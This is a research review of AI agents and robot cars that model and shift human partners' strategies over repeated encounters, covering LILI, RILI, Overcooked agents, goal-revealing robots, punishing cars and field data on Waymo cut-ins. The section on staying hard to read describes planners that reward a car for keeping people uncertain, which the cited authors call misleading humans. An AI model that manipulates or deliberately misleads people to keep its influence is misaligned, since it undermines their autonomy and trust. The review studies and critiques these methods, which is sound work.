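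$$\max_{\mathcal{E},\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_{\mathcal{D}}\big(s_{t+1}^{i},\,r_t^{i}\mid s_t^{i},\,a_t^{i},\,z^{i}\big),\qquad z^{i}=\mathcal{E}(\tau^{i-1})$$

Here *i* counts encounters and *t* counts the *H* moments within each one. The decoder can predict well only if *z* captures everything about the partner that affects the agent, but *z* need not capture anything else. If the commuter comes to dislike the car but drives exactly as before, training does not push *z* to encode her dislike.

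The third part is a policy, π(*a* | *s*, *z*), which chooses actions based on the current state and the guess. Xie and colleagues train it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC trains a "critic" network to estimate how much reward will eventually follow each action, and shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

An agent can use such guesses purely to adapt to its partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a similar encoder and decoder to predict a partner's next few actions, and clusters the strategies so that an agent can coordinate with partners it has never met. LILI's policy also shifts its partner's strategy, because of the reward it maximises.

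### Why a longer horizon produces influence

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,z^{i})\Big]$$

The inner sum is the reward from one encounter. The outer sum runs over all encounters, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later ones less weight.

For example, the driver behind the car that has to slow traffic near roadworks might either follow it or avoid it on a given day. If she is following, a sudden stop gives the car a reward of 1 but makes her avoid it the next day. Slowing gradually gives a reward of only 0.6, but she keeps following. When she avoids the car, it gets no reward, and she follows again the next day. A car that maximises each day's reward separately will always stop suddenly and average 0.5 a day, while one that always slows gradually averages 0.6. Slowing gradually gives a higher discounted sum of rewards whenever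 γ is above two thirds.

Today's action enters the record τ, which the encoder turns into tomorrow's *z*, and tomorrow's reward depends on *z*. Summing rewards over encounters lets the critic credit today's action with that later reward. An agent trained on one encounter at a time may predict the driver's next strategy just as accurately, but changing that strategy doesn't increase the reward it is trained to maximize. Neither agent's reward includes a separate term for influence.

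Xie and colleagues tested this by comparing LILI with a "no influence" version that uses the same encoder but maximises only the current encounter's reward. In the clearest test, the agent moves a point towards a target hidden on a circle. The target shifts clockwise if the agent finished the last encounter inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. The no-influence version heads straight for the target every time. Full LILI stops short or overshoots, which keeps the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point and makes later trips shorter.

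The partners in these tests followed scripts:

| Task | How the scripted partner changes | SAC without *z* | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | Moves according to where the agent finished | Reward −5.05 | Reward −0.72 |
| Lunar lander | Landing pad alternates between two places | Lands about half the time | Learns the pattern and lands |
| Overtaking, simple simulator | Moves into the lane the agent used last time | Succeeds about half the time | Close to the best possible |
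| Overtaking, 3D simulator | Blocks the lane the agent used last time | Succeeds nearly half the time | Eventually passes every time |
| Air hockey, two robot arms | Aims away from the last block | Blocks 44% of shots | Blocks 91% of shots |

An agent that could see the hidden target scored −0.54 on the first task. LILI also beat two other learning methods: SLAC, which infers a general hidden state, and LILAC, which assumes the partner's strategy changes regardless of what the agent does.

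The agent could gain from influencing its partner in only two of the five tasks. In the lander and driving tasks, every partner strategy was equally good for the agent, so LILI matched the no-influence version. In air hockey, the agent earned a bonus for blocking shots on the left. The no-influence version faced left, middle and right shots equally often, while LILI drew 41% of shots to the left. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so LILI could have drawn at most about half. LILI's average reward was 1.15 per encounter, compared with 1.00 for the no-influence version.

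These partners were also easy to model, since most reacted only to the previous encounter. When the hidden target responded to the majority of the last 11 encounters, LILI's reward fell to −4.49, not far above SAC's −5.16. Random variation in the size of the target's steps lowered the reward less.

The study's only human partner was an expert at air hockey, who practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots against each robot, aiming away from where the robot had last blocked, as the scripted striker had. The no-influence version blocked 29 shots and SAC blocked 18. Full LILI was not part of this comparison because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people's shots were imperfect. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with ten or more people, but pandemic restrictions on the laboratory left too little time. Their human evidence therefore shows that the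 robot could anticipate one person, but not whether it could influence anyone.

### Partners who follow different rules

LILI assumes that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. Real commuters follow different rules. After meeting a car that won't yield, one leaves it a gap and another speeds up to block it. *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) extends the method to partners who follow different rules or switch between them. Its encoder uses the last four encounters instead of one, because a pattern across several encounters can indicate which rule the partner is using. When a new partner arrives, the robot can keep its policy fixed and retrain only the encoder and decoder. It then picks the behaviour with the highest predicted reward from those it used with earlier partners.

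Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, keep the name RILI but infer the strategy *z* and the response rule φ separately:

$$z^{i}=\mathcal{E}_z(\tau^{i}),\qquad \phi^{i}=\mathcal{E}_\phi(z^{i},z^{i-1},z^{i-2},z^{i-3}),\qquad z^{i+1}=g(\phi^{i},z^{i},\tau^{i})$$

One encoder identifies the strategy that the partner has just used. Another estimates the rule, which Parekh and Losey write as *p*, from the last four strategies, and a third network, *g*, predicts the next strategy. The policy also receives a measure of the uncertainty in these estimates, so that it can act cautiously when a prediction is doubtful. The method treats the rule as constant over those four encounters, whereas Mun and colleagues model a belief that drifts slowly over many encounters.

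In one simulation, each agent played 30,000 encounters of the hidden-target game with about 300 scripted partners, each with a different step size. RILI came close to the score of an agent that could see the target. LILI did no better than SAC, and neither did SILI, a variant of LILI that also rewards the agent for keeping its partner's strategy stable. After this training, RILI could still coordinate with its first five partners. It did less well on a harder task, where it had to predict which three of eight blocks the partner would choose and in what order, and it still fell short of the best possible score after 50,000 encounters.

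Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how badly a trained agent should do with partners it has not met. Put the cost of an encounter on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $C_{\mathcal S}$ be the average cost with the *N* partners met so far and $C_{\mathcal P}$ the average over the whole population. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$C_{\mathcal P}\;\le\; C_{\mathcal S}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

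KL measures how far training has moved the agent's estimates of *z* and φ from their starting distribution. Even if KL were zero, the margin at 95% confidence would be about 0.26 after 40 partners, a quarter of the scale, and reducing it to 0.10 would take about 330 partners. The guarantee also requires new partners to come from the same population as the old ones, so it does not extend to people if a robot has trained only with scripted partners.

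### Towers and tag with people

In the first RILI study with people, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks towards each of 18 participants, who built a tower from them. The robot earned more reward when the tower was closer to a target order that the participants did not know. It could steer them only by changing how far it pushed each block. Each person built 35 towers with either RILI or SILI. RILI learned to space the blocks out so that people picked them up in a useful order, while SILI often left all four at similar distances. RILI earned significantly more over the last five towers (F(1,88) = 72.06, p < 0.001). The 88 degrees of freedom suggest that the test treated the final 90 towers as independent observations. Since only 18 people built them, the p-value is probably too small.

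Parekh and colleagues expected every participant to build from the bottom up, so they told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot had practised the first two rules with simulated partners but had never encountered the third. It got people to build its target tower by working out their assigned rule and supplying blocks to suit it, so nobody had to change how they built.

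The tag study by Parekh and Losey gave people more freedom. Twenty-two participants chose hiding places on a circle, and an initially untrained agent tried to reach them over 15,000 rounds with each method. Participants could move up to a quarter of the way round the circle each time, a limit Parekh and Losey set because everyone in early trials had moved to the point directly opposite the agent. RILI caught people (finished within half a radius of them) 37% more often than LILI.

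The agent started every round in the upper half of the circle, so it did better when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people facing RILI hid in the upper half significantly more often than people facing LILI (p < 0.001). This is the best evidence in the LILI and RILI results that the agent can shift the strategies of people who choose their own. The evidence is weaker than the number of rounds suggests, because if the participants shared the rounds evenly, each played about 680 against each agent, and the last 1,000 came from only about two people.

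Parekh and Losey's other study had 11 participants and tested prediction more than influence. In each round the person chose one of five blocks and the robot tried to choose the same one, without seeing the person's choice. The robot had practised with simulated people who copied it, avoided its choices or ignored it. RILI matched 10 of the 11 participants more often than LILI did. LILI reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, a sensible choice for a robot that cannot predict its partner. The participants had instructions to keep to one pattern, so the robot had little opportunity to change them. Even so, LILI changed the behaviour of two people without having a useful model of them: they tended to copy the robot's previous choice, so they also ended up choosing the middle block.

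### Learning influence from recordings of people

Scripted partners cannot reproduce all the ways people play imperfectly, and learning by trial and error with real people can be unsafe. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train an agent only on recordings of people playing together in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks put ingredients into pots, plate the soup and deliver it.

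Players in this game rarely try to influence each other, so the recordings contain few examples worth copying. Offline reinforcement learning can overcome this by combining pieces of different games. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, by making each estimate match the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next step. Suppose a player in one game changes plans and leaves a plate on a counter, and a player in another game picks up a nearby plate and delivers a soup. From the second game, the method learns a high value for having a plate beside the partner. It then passes that value back to putting a plate there, even though no recorded game contains both events.

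The method can also go wrong by assigning a high value to an action that nobody in the recordings tried. Hong and colleagues use conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\Big)$$

The penalty pushes down the estimates for all actions relative to $a_{\text{data}}$, the action that the recorded player took.

For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary games and five in which one player also had the secret task of moving ingredients to counters. They then changed the rewards so that a soup was worth double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with the trained agents, in 30 games for each kitchen and method. The offline agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings and one trained in a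 simulator with a population of artificial partners. In one game it left a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch more ingredients, and the partner put down an onion to plate the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this manoeuvre was not in the recordings.

The plate prompted a single action, but in the second experiment Hong and colleagues wanted the agent to change its partner's strategy for the rest of the game. Tomato soups were again worth double, and the kitchens had room for the agent to block its partner's path to the onions. Blocking wastes time once the partner has switched to tomatoes. LILI's estimate of *z* changes only between encounters, but this agent needs one that can change during a game. This agent's encoder infers *z* from the last four states, and a penalty discourages sudden jumps. The training data were 20 games per kitchen in which one player knew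 about the bonus and the other knew only that some information was missing.

With the same ten people, the new agent blocked the onions while its partner seemed headed for them, then went back to its own cooking when the partner turned to the tomatoes. It outscored both a version of LILI adapted to recordings and an agent with no estimate of *z*. It also outscored an agent that received the same recent history but had no separate training to infer a strategy, a result Hong and colleagues had not expected.

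To find out whether influence explained the higher scores, the researchers paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new agent's advantage did not come simply from cooking better. But the scripted partner was also completely predictable, so an agent whose only skill was anticipating people's changes of plan would have lost its advantage too. Testing the agents with a scripted partner that ignored them but varied its choices as much as people do would help separate influence from anticipation.

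Hong and colleagues also report that the agent and its human partner earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. They attribute the rise to the partner, since the agent changes its behaviour only when the partner does. Some of the rise would probably happen anyway, because no soup is ready when a game begins. Each game lasted 400 steps, and the researchers did not test whether people would still prefer tomatoes the next day or with another cook.

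### Steering people to reveal a goal

A robot can also steer someone in order to learn about them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, assume that a person's goal stays fixed throughout an interaction, and have the robot guide the person into situations where their next move will reveal it. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal *g*, a set of plausible ways to pursue it. Averaging over that set gives a prediction $\bar\pi_g$ of the person's next action. For each state *s*, and history *h* where the robot has one, the robot adds up how much the predictions for different goals disagree:

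$$M(s,h)=\sum_{\{g,\,g'\}}D\big(\bar\pi_{g},\,\bar\pi_{g'}\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair of goals, and *D* measures how far apart the two predictions are at that state and history. Ghose and colleagues call a state a critical decision point if *M* exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a cook is making either a salad or a stew, and both need kale. Fetching the kale doesn't reveal which dish she is making, but putting it in the bowl or the pan makes her goal much clearer. A robot helping her can make this happen sooner by fetching the other shared ingredients itself, which leaves her to choose between the bowl and the pan. In the cooking task, the robot's planner looks four moves ahead and favours actions that would be useful for many recipes, in case its guess about her goal is wrong.

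With simulated cooks and 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps per meal. A planner that sought the largest immediate change in the robot's belief added 7.02, and one that inferred the goal without steering added 11.0. A version of the method that ignored earlier actions added 9.46.

Ghose and colleagues also tried hide-and-seek, in which the robot seeker shows itself to make the hider flee towards a revealing spot. The seeker then stays out of sight while the hider returns to its planned route. In 30 trials with real robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 timesteps on average. Random exploration took 39 timesteps longer, and direct pursuit took 24 longer.

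The only human participants in these experiments were the researchers themselves. One drove the hider along assigned routes in the real-robot games. A researcher also played the cook in the two real-robot cooking trials, where the method added one unnecessary step in one trial and three in the other, while the alternatives added seven to ten.

The method also assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goals, and steering could break the second assumption. In the *Overcooked* study, a plate left on the counter was enough to make someone drop an onion and do something else. If the cook has not decided between salad and stew, she might put the kale in the bowl because the robot has just set the bowl beside her. Because the robot treats goals as fixed, it would count this as evidence that she had wanted salad from the start, and it could not tell that it had helped create that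 goal.

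## Why does influence fade as people get to know the robot?

A leader-follower planner predicts the same response to the same manoeuvre, however often the driver has seen it. Sagheb and colleagues tested this by having people encounter the same simulated car repeatedly. The car treated every encounter as a separate Stackelberg game. It earned more reward the slower the participant drove, and lost 10 points for a collision. Participants earned points for progress along the road and lost points for collisions.

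Everyone met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching an animation of how each encounter began and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got in a fixed time. The car slowed people down at first, but most had learned to get past it by the end. The tests compare first and last encounters:

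| Setting | Online: passed more often by the end? | In person: got further by the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Yes (Z = −4.583, p < .001) | Yes (t(9) = −2.4, p < .05) |
| Intersection | Yes (Z = −3.838, p < .001) | Yes (t(9) = −3.1, p < .05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (Z = −1.155, p = .248) | Yes (t(9) = −5.6, p < .001) |
| All three | Yes (Z = −5.798, p < .001) | Yes (t(29) = −5.952, p < .001) |

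Online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence there from the start. Yet the people who drove improved most consistently at the roundabout. This may be because a driver can lose time to another car without fully yielding, which the online participants' two-option menu didn't record. As the car's influence faded, online participants came to ignore its manoeuvres, while the drivers anticipated them and went around.

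Some of the improvement could come from practice. Sagheb and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the in-person drivers train until they consistently reached expert scores, but the training roads were empty, so the drivers may still have been learning how to overtake any car. A comparison group that met a car not programmed to slow them down would have separated learning to overtake from learning how the robot car behaves.

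The rewards also made some fading likely. Participants scored by going faster and the car scored by slowing them down, so anyone who got better at the game reduced the car's influence. When going along with the robot benefits the person, learning should strengthen the influence. For example, a driver who learns that a car backs up at junctions to let her through has good reason to keep going first. The study is therefore good evidence that people learn to escape influence that works against them, but weak evidence about influence that helps them.

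### Letting the response rule change

To address this, Sagheb and colleagues plan with their two-level model of the driver, in which the robot's actions change both her latent strategy *z* and, more slowly, her response rule φ. They combine *z* and φ with the traffic state *s* into a larger state, *x* = (*s*, *z*, φ), and the robot tries to control all of it. A few weeks of merging could change the commuter's rule from hanging back to, for example, closing the gap whenever she sees the car, and the planner can take that into account.

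The car observes *s* but not *z* or φ, which makes this a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a partially observable process in which some of the state is visible. The car looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over all the encounters. A merge can increase reward now, reduce it later by changing how she responds, and also reveal which rule she is following. Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, so Sagheb and colleagues use the POMCPOW algorithm, which samples possible values of the hidden state and simulates what might follow from each.

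The older methods are simplified versions of this problem. To get the Stackelberg planner, suppose that the person can see the robot's whole plan, let *z* be that plan, and delete φ:

$$z^{t+1}=\mathbf{a}_R,\qquad \phi=\varnothing$$

The robot knows its own plan, so nothing remains hidden and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. This leaves the nested optimisation that Sadigh used.

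To get latent-strategy methods such as LILI, keep *z* but freeze the rule:

$$\phi^{t+1}=\phi^t$$

If the robot then plans as though it will learn the hidden values at the next step, a shortcut known as QMDP, it has no reason to act just to find out more about the person. It can treat its single best guess at *z* and φ as fact and plan from there. An agent like this can learn that the commuter hangs back after a merge, but when she abandons that habit, it has to learn her new one from scratch.

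The derivation shows what each method leaves out, but it doesn't predict how any real driver will change. Sagheb and colleagues' framework doesn't specify what φ contains or how quickly it changes, so a designer has to decide both. The mathematics doesn't require splitting *z* from φ, since together they form one larger hidden state, but the split is useful because it reminds designers to include slow changes.

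Including the rule for how the driver adapts helped a great deal in simulation, where Sagheb and colleagues knew that rule. One simulated driver began as a follower. She switched to leading, expecting the car to respond to her, if it had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and she went back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the full planner held back her progress more than the Stackelberg planner did (t(99) = −10.73, p < .001), with fewer collisions (t(99) = −16.01, p < .001). But the full planner's φ represented whether she was leading or following, which was exactly what changed.

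A second set of simulations compared the full planner with the latent-strategy method of Parekh and Losey. In each of three tasks, 50 simulated people met the robot 100 times and sometimes changed the rule by which they chose their next move. The full planner achieved its intended outcome significantly more often in all three tasks. In the pursuit game, for instance, it trapped the evader at the top of the circle. Real people are harder to model because nobody can give the planner a description of what they will learn.

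### Staying hard to read

The full planner is too slow for many robots, so Sagheb and colleagues also derive a shortcut called One-Step. In One-Step, *z* is the person's own reward function and φ is the person's belief about the robot's reward. For a driver near a robot car, φ might be how likely she thinks it is that the car's reward favors avoiding a collision. As she becomes surer of the car's reward, she can anticipate what the car will do.

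Under the QMDP shortcut, the robot expects the hidden values to come into view at the next step, so it gives no thought to how its actions change her belief. One-Step moves the moment of discovery back to two steps from now. One change in her belief then falls inside the robot's planning, and the robot scores that change by adding a bonus to its reward:

$$R_R=\sum_{s\in\xi} r_R(s)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\phi^{t+1}),\qquad \mathcal{H}(\phi)=-\sum_k \phi_k\log\phi_k$$

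Here ξ is the sequence of states that the two agents' actions produce, and $\phi_k$ is the probability the person gives to the *k*-th possible reward function. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of her belief, which is zero when she is certain of the robot's reward function and highest when she thinks every possibility is equally likely. The robot tries to keep its influence by keeping her uncertain, and the designer sets λ to determine how much reward it will give up to do so.

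The robot also needs to predict how she will update her belief. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, an earlier version of this work, use the rule

$$b^{i+1}(r)\;\propto\; b^{i}(r)\,\exp\big(R_r\big)$$

in which *b* is her belief, *i* counts encounters and $R_r$ is the total that the robot's behaviour would earn if *r* were its true reward. She moves towards whichever reward would make the robot's behaviour look most sensible.

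Suppose the commuter is 90% sure that a car is careful rather than bold. Suppose yielding scores one point higher under the careful reward than under the bold one, and holding its line scores one point higher under the bold reward than under the careful one. If the car yields again, she becomes 96% sure that it is careful, and the entropy of her belief falls from 0.47 to 0.24 bits. If it holds its line, she becomes only 77% sure, and the entropy rises to 0.78 bits. Holding its line therefore earns a bonus 0.54λ larger than yielding does. If λ is large enough, the car will hold its line even when that earns somewhat less immediate reward.

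If she were 90% sure that the car was bold, the same calculation would favour yielding. The bonus therefore makes the car act against her expectations whenever she becomes too sure of them, so over many mornings the car alternates between yielding and pressing on.

This bonus does not strictly follow from the MOMDP. The original objective counts only the robot's task reward, so uncertainty has no value in itself. Adding the bonus assumes that people who are unsure about a robot tend to yield to it, which is plausible when the alternative is a crash. If the commuter gains 1 point by going first and loses 100 in a crash, going first is worthwhile only if she puts the chance of a crash below about 1%, so a little doubt is enough to make her wait. But the bonus keeps rewarding the car for creating more doubt after that. It also rewards the car for yielding to someone who is already convinced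 that it never yields, even though that is when she would be most likely to give way.

Robot designers usually want people to understand what a robot intends. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they were proposing the opposite, and wrote that robots "may *mislead* humans" to stay influential. Whether that amounts to manipulation is an ethical question that can't be answered with a driving score. They also described two other ways to make a robot less predictable. One adds random noise to its movements, within limits meant to prevent collisions with people. The other rewards the robot for following paths unlike its earlier ones. Either method can make the details of a manoeuvre harder to foresee, but a person may still work out what the robot will do when it matters.

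### A drone and a simulated road

Sagheb and colleagues tried One-Step on a flying drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks and build a tower, and the drone repeatedly crossed their path to monitor blocks elsewhere. The drone received a higher reward for crossing quickly, so it did best when the person waited. If the person insisted on going first, it backed up. Each participant interacted with a Stackelberg drone 25 times and a One-Step drone 25 times. About half started with each.

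The Stackelberg drone always gave way once the person came within a fixed distance. The entropy bonus made the One-Step drone switch at random between a smaller and a larger distance. The Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time reversing (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), which Sagheb and colleagues take to mean that the drone had less influence.

That test treats each crossing as if it came from a different person. A paired test on 11 people would have 10 degrees of freedom, and even pairing up every crossing would give only 274 degrees of freedom. The measure also depends partly on the drone's own behaviour. A drone that gives way only at close range will reverse less, even next to somebody who ignores it. How often people stopped or slowed down would have been better evidence that the drone had changed their behaviour.

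The drone study provides little evidence about fading, either. The Stackelberg drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, as one would expect if people had learned when it gave way, but the increase was not statistically significant (t(10) = −1.45, p = .09). The main result could therefore reflect a difference between the drones that was there from the start.

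The driving study had 20 participants and compared the full planner with the Stackelberg car and a noisy version of that car, which added random variation to its movements. Each person met every car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 trials per person. The car again earned reward by slowing the driver, and the driver scored by making progress.

| Outcome | Highway | Intersection |
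|---|---|---|
| Driver's progress | Least with the full planner (F(1,599) = 97.7, p < .001) | Least with the full planner (F(1,599) = 25.9, p < .001) |
| Car's reward | Highest with the full planner (F(1,599) = 21.0, p < .001) | Highest with the full planner (F(1,599) = 19.8, p < .001) |
| Collisions | Full planner about level with the noisy car (F(1,599) = 8.6, p = .003) | Fewest with the full planner (F(1,599) = 75.2, p < .001) |

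Participants also rated each car from 1 to 7. They found the full planner's car harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < .05) and the noisy one (p < .001). They also felt they had changed their own driving more in response to it than to either of the others (p < .05 for both). These tests are more trustworthy than the F values in the table because their sample size is the number of people, whereas the F values treat 20 people's 600 encounters as 600 independent cases.

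The noisy car shows that random movement is not enough, since drivers still adapted to it. In Sagheb and colleagues' example trajectories from the intersection, the full planner's car was still crossing in front of the participant at the end of 30 encounters, when the other two cars no longer could. The full planner's car had no entropy bonus. It used the same reward as the others, and its unpredictability came from planning around what the driver might learn. Only the drone study supports the bonus.

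The tests in the table compare averages over all the encounters, so they show that the full planner influenced drivers more overall, but not that its influence lasted. Showing that would require testing whether its lead held or grew between the first encounters and the last. The example trajectories suggest that it did, but they are weaker evidence than a trend across all 20 people.

The participants were also an unusual sample of road users. They came from the Virginia Tech community and were mostly in their early twenties; 16 of the 20 drivers and 10 of the 11 people in the drone study were men. Sixteen of the drivers had played racing games, and the simulated crashes could not hurt anybody. Each encounter began as soon as the last one ended, so a month of the commuter's mornings took only minutes. A real commuter has a day between encounters, and might forget some of what they learned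 and so learn more slowly, or talk to friends who drive past the same cars and so learn about the whole fleet at once. People may also lose trust in a robot they cannot understand, and Mun and colleagues' BAIT controller weighs that loss against influence.

### Predictable but firm

The Stackelberg car was easy to learn, and drivers faced no penalty in later encounters for getting past it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, added such a penalty but kept the car easy to learn. In their online game, a person and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever starts closer has the right of way. Participants could earn up to 13 cents a round and lost a cent for every two seconds they took.

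For 18 participants, the car was always cautious. It went first when it had the right of way, but backed off the bridge if the person drove at it. Cooper and colleagues use "bullying" to mean driving at the car or blocking it until the round runs out. For another 37 participants, the car began in the same way but punished bullying in the next round. It then went back to cooperating if the person had followed the rules.

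The punishment had to deter people without being dangerous or needlessly slow for the car. Cooper and colleagues choose the policy that earns the car the most, subject to a cap θ on what the person can earn:

$$\pi_A^*=\arg\max_{\pi_A:\;V_B(\pi_A,\,M(\pi_A))\,\le\,\theta} V_A(\pi_A,M(\pi_A))$$

$V_A$ and $V_B$ are the expected earnings of the car and the person, and $M(\pi_A)$ is the person's best response to the car's policy. With no cap, the car's best policy is to bully the person every time. The harshest punishment would be blocking the bridge permanently. With θ at two cents, the car blocks the person for 18 seconds and then finishes crossing. It also honks when somebody bullies it and throughout the round when it retaliates.

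About 15% of people in both groups never bullied the car. Among those who did, all 16 who faced the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the car that punished them (p = .0016). Most of those 17 stopped after a few more rounds. One participant called the cautious car "completely submissive". Another said that bullying the punishing car gained a little money that "was quickly lost in the next round".

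People didn't seem to resent the punishment. Of those who met the cautious car, 91% rated its driving as fair, compared with 85% for the punishing car, and the difference was not significant. People judged their own driving more harshly when they could bully the car freely. Only 32% of those who met the cautious car rated their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of those who met the punishing car.

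The punishing car complicates the case for keeping robots hard to read. It followed a simple rule, signaled its mood with a horn, and kept its influence because people understood it. Early trials suggested that the horn mattered, because without it participants didn't understand why the car was punishing them. Cooper and colleagues did not test the horn and the punishment separately, so some of the effect could come from the honking.

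A firm rule like this is also more likely to last when the person gains from cooperating. In the bridge game, both sides do reasonably well if they take turns. Sagheb and colleagues' car, however, was meant to slow drivers down, and drivers who figured that out had no reason to help.

Retaliation would be much harder on a public road. The rounds of the game followed one another directly, but a commuter who cuts off a robotaxi may next meet a different car from the same fleet a week later. The company would have to recognise her and keep a record of what she did. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also punish everybody behind her.

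### Cautious cars on real roads

Some drivers already treat robotaxis much as people treated the cautious car on the bridge. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a user describes other vehicles cutting in while a robotaxi hesitates, which can keep it from moving at all. These stories, and those Nordhoff and colleagues heard from city residents, show that exploitation happens but not how often.

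Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same behaviour in recordings made by Waymo's sensors. They found 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a human-driven car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars (p < .001). A difference remained when they compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, with gaps of 7.51 metres for the Waymo and 9.25 metres for the other cars.

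The difference is small relative to how much gaps vary (d = −0.22), and exploitation is only one explanation. The Waymo leaves more room ahead of it than human drivers do, which changes when and how people can move in. Drivers who cut in front of it were also going a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of human-driven cars. A faster car needs less room because it pulls away once it is in the lane, and in 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the gap was not closing when the other car crossed into the Waymo's lane. Alhuraish and colleagues instead read the higher speed as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to make way.

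The shortest gaps, under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4% in front of human-driven cars. One might expect the reverse if drivers were taking any gap they could. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have correctly judged that the car brakes reliably and adjusted their idea of a safe gap, without meaning to take advantage of the car. The recordings last about nine seconds each and don't follow individual drivers from day to day, so they can't show whether anyone learned this from experience.

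The Dutch field test *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* observed people over several encounters. Drivers who followed the supposedly automated car before overtaking it left smaller gaps when pulling back in as the encounters went on (r = −0.509, p = .005). Drivers who overtook without slowing down showed no such trend. A professional drove the test car in a similar style whether or not it was presented as automated, so the participants were probably responding to what they expected of it.

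The same test found no difference in how closely people followed the two kinds of car. A driver who follows has to keep a safe gap, whereas one who pulls in ahead leaves that to the car behind. People seem to take liberties mainly when they can leave the machine to manage the risk. An early pilot study by the British transport consultancy TRL found less of this behavior. Most participants based their decision on the size of the gap, and only a few felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated car. TRL attributed this to people's limited experience with such cars and expected some drivers to adapt as the cars became common.

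Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal described one that set off from a four-way stop alongside the next car so it would not have to wait its turn. Waymo's Chris Ludwick told the newspaper that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also describes the earlier cars as deferential. Drivers now have a new style to learn, and they may learn it quickly. Some of the Austin residents quoted by InsideEVs had already noticed the cars driving more aggressively.

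Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that regulators could consider whether automated cars should vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers cannot count on them to give way. This is closer to the approach of Sagheb and colleagues. A company running thousands of cars would have to keep this working as local drivers learn how the cars behave and tell one another. A simpler first step would be to measure cut-ins before and after Waymo changed its cars' driving style, which would show whether drivers leave an assertive car more room and whether they still do so months later.

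## What can a planner gain from a partner who learns?

When a company makes its cars more assertive, it pays for the change at first, because drivers still expect the cars to give way. A small game shows how a planner might weigh that cost against later gains. The car and the commuter meet at the same merge every morning, and each either goes or yields:

| | Commuter goes | Commuter yields |
|---|---|---|
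| **Car goes** | Car −10, commuter −10 | Car 2, commuter 0 |
| **Car yields** | Car 0, commuter 2 | Car 1, commuter 1 |

The commuter tracks how often the car has yielded and picks the action with the higher expected value at that frequency. If she estimates the chance that the car will yield at *p*, going is worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10 to her, and yielding is worth *p*. She therefore yields only when *p* is below 10/11, or about 91%.

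Suppose the car has yielded on 20 mornings in a row. The commuter now goes every time and earns 2, while the car earns 0. If the car starts going too, they collide. One collision lowers her estimate of the chance that it will yield to 20/21, and a second lowers it to 20/22, or 10/11, which leaves her indifferent between going and yielding. If she goes once more, the third collision lowers it to 20/23, about 87%, and she begins to yield. By then each has lost 30 points. The car now earns 2 a morning, so it breaks even after 15 more mornings. The commuter's earnings have fallen from 2 a morning to 0, and they stay there because her estimate falls further every morning the car goes.

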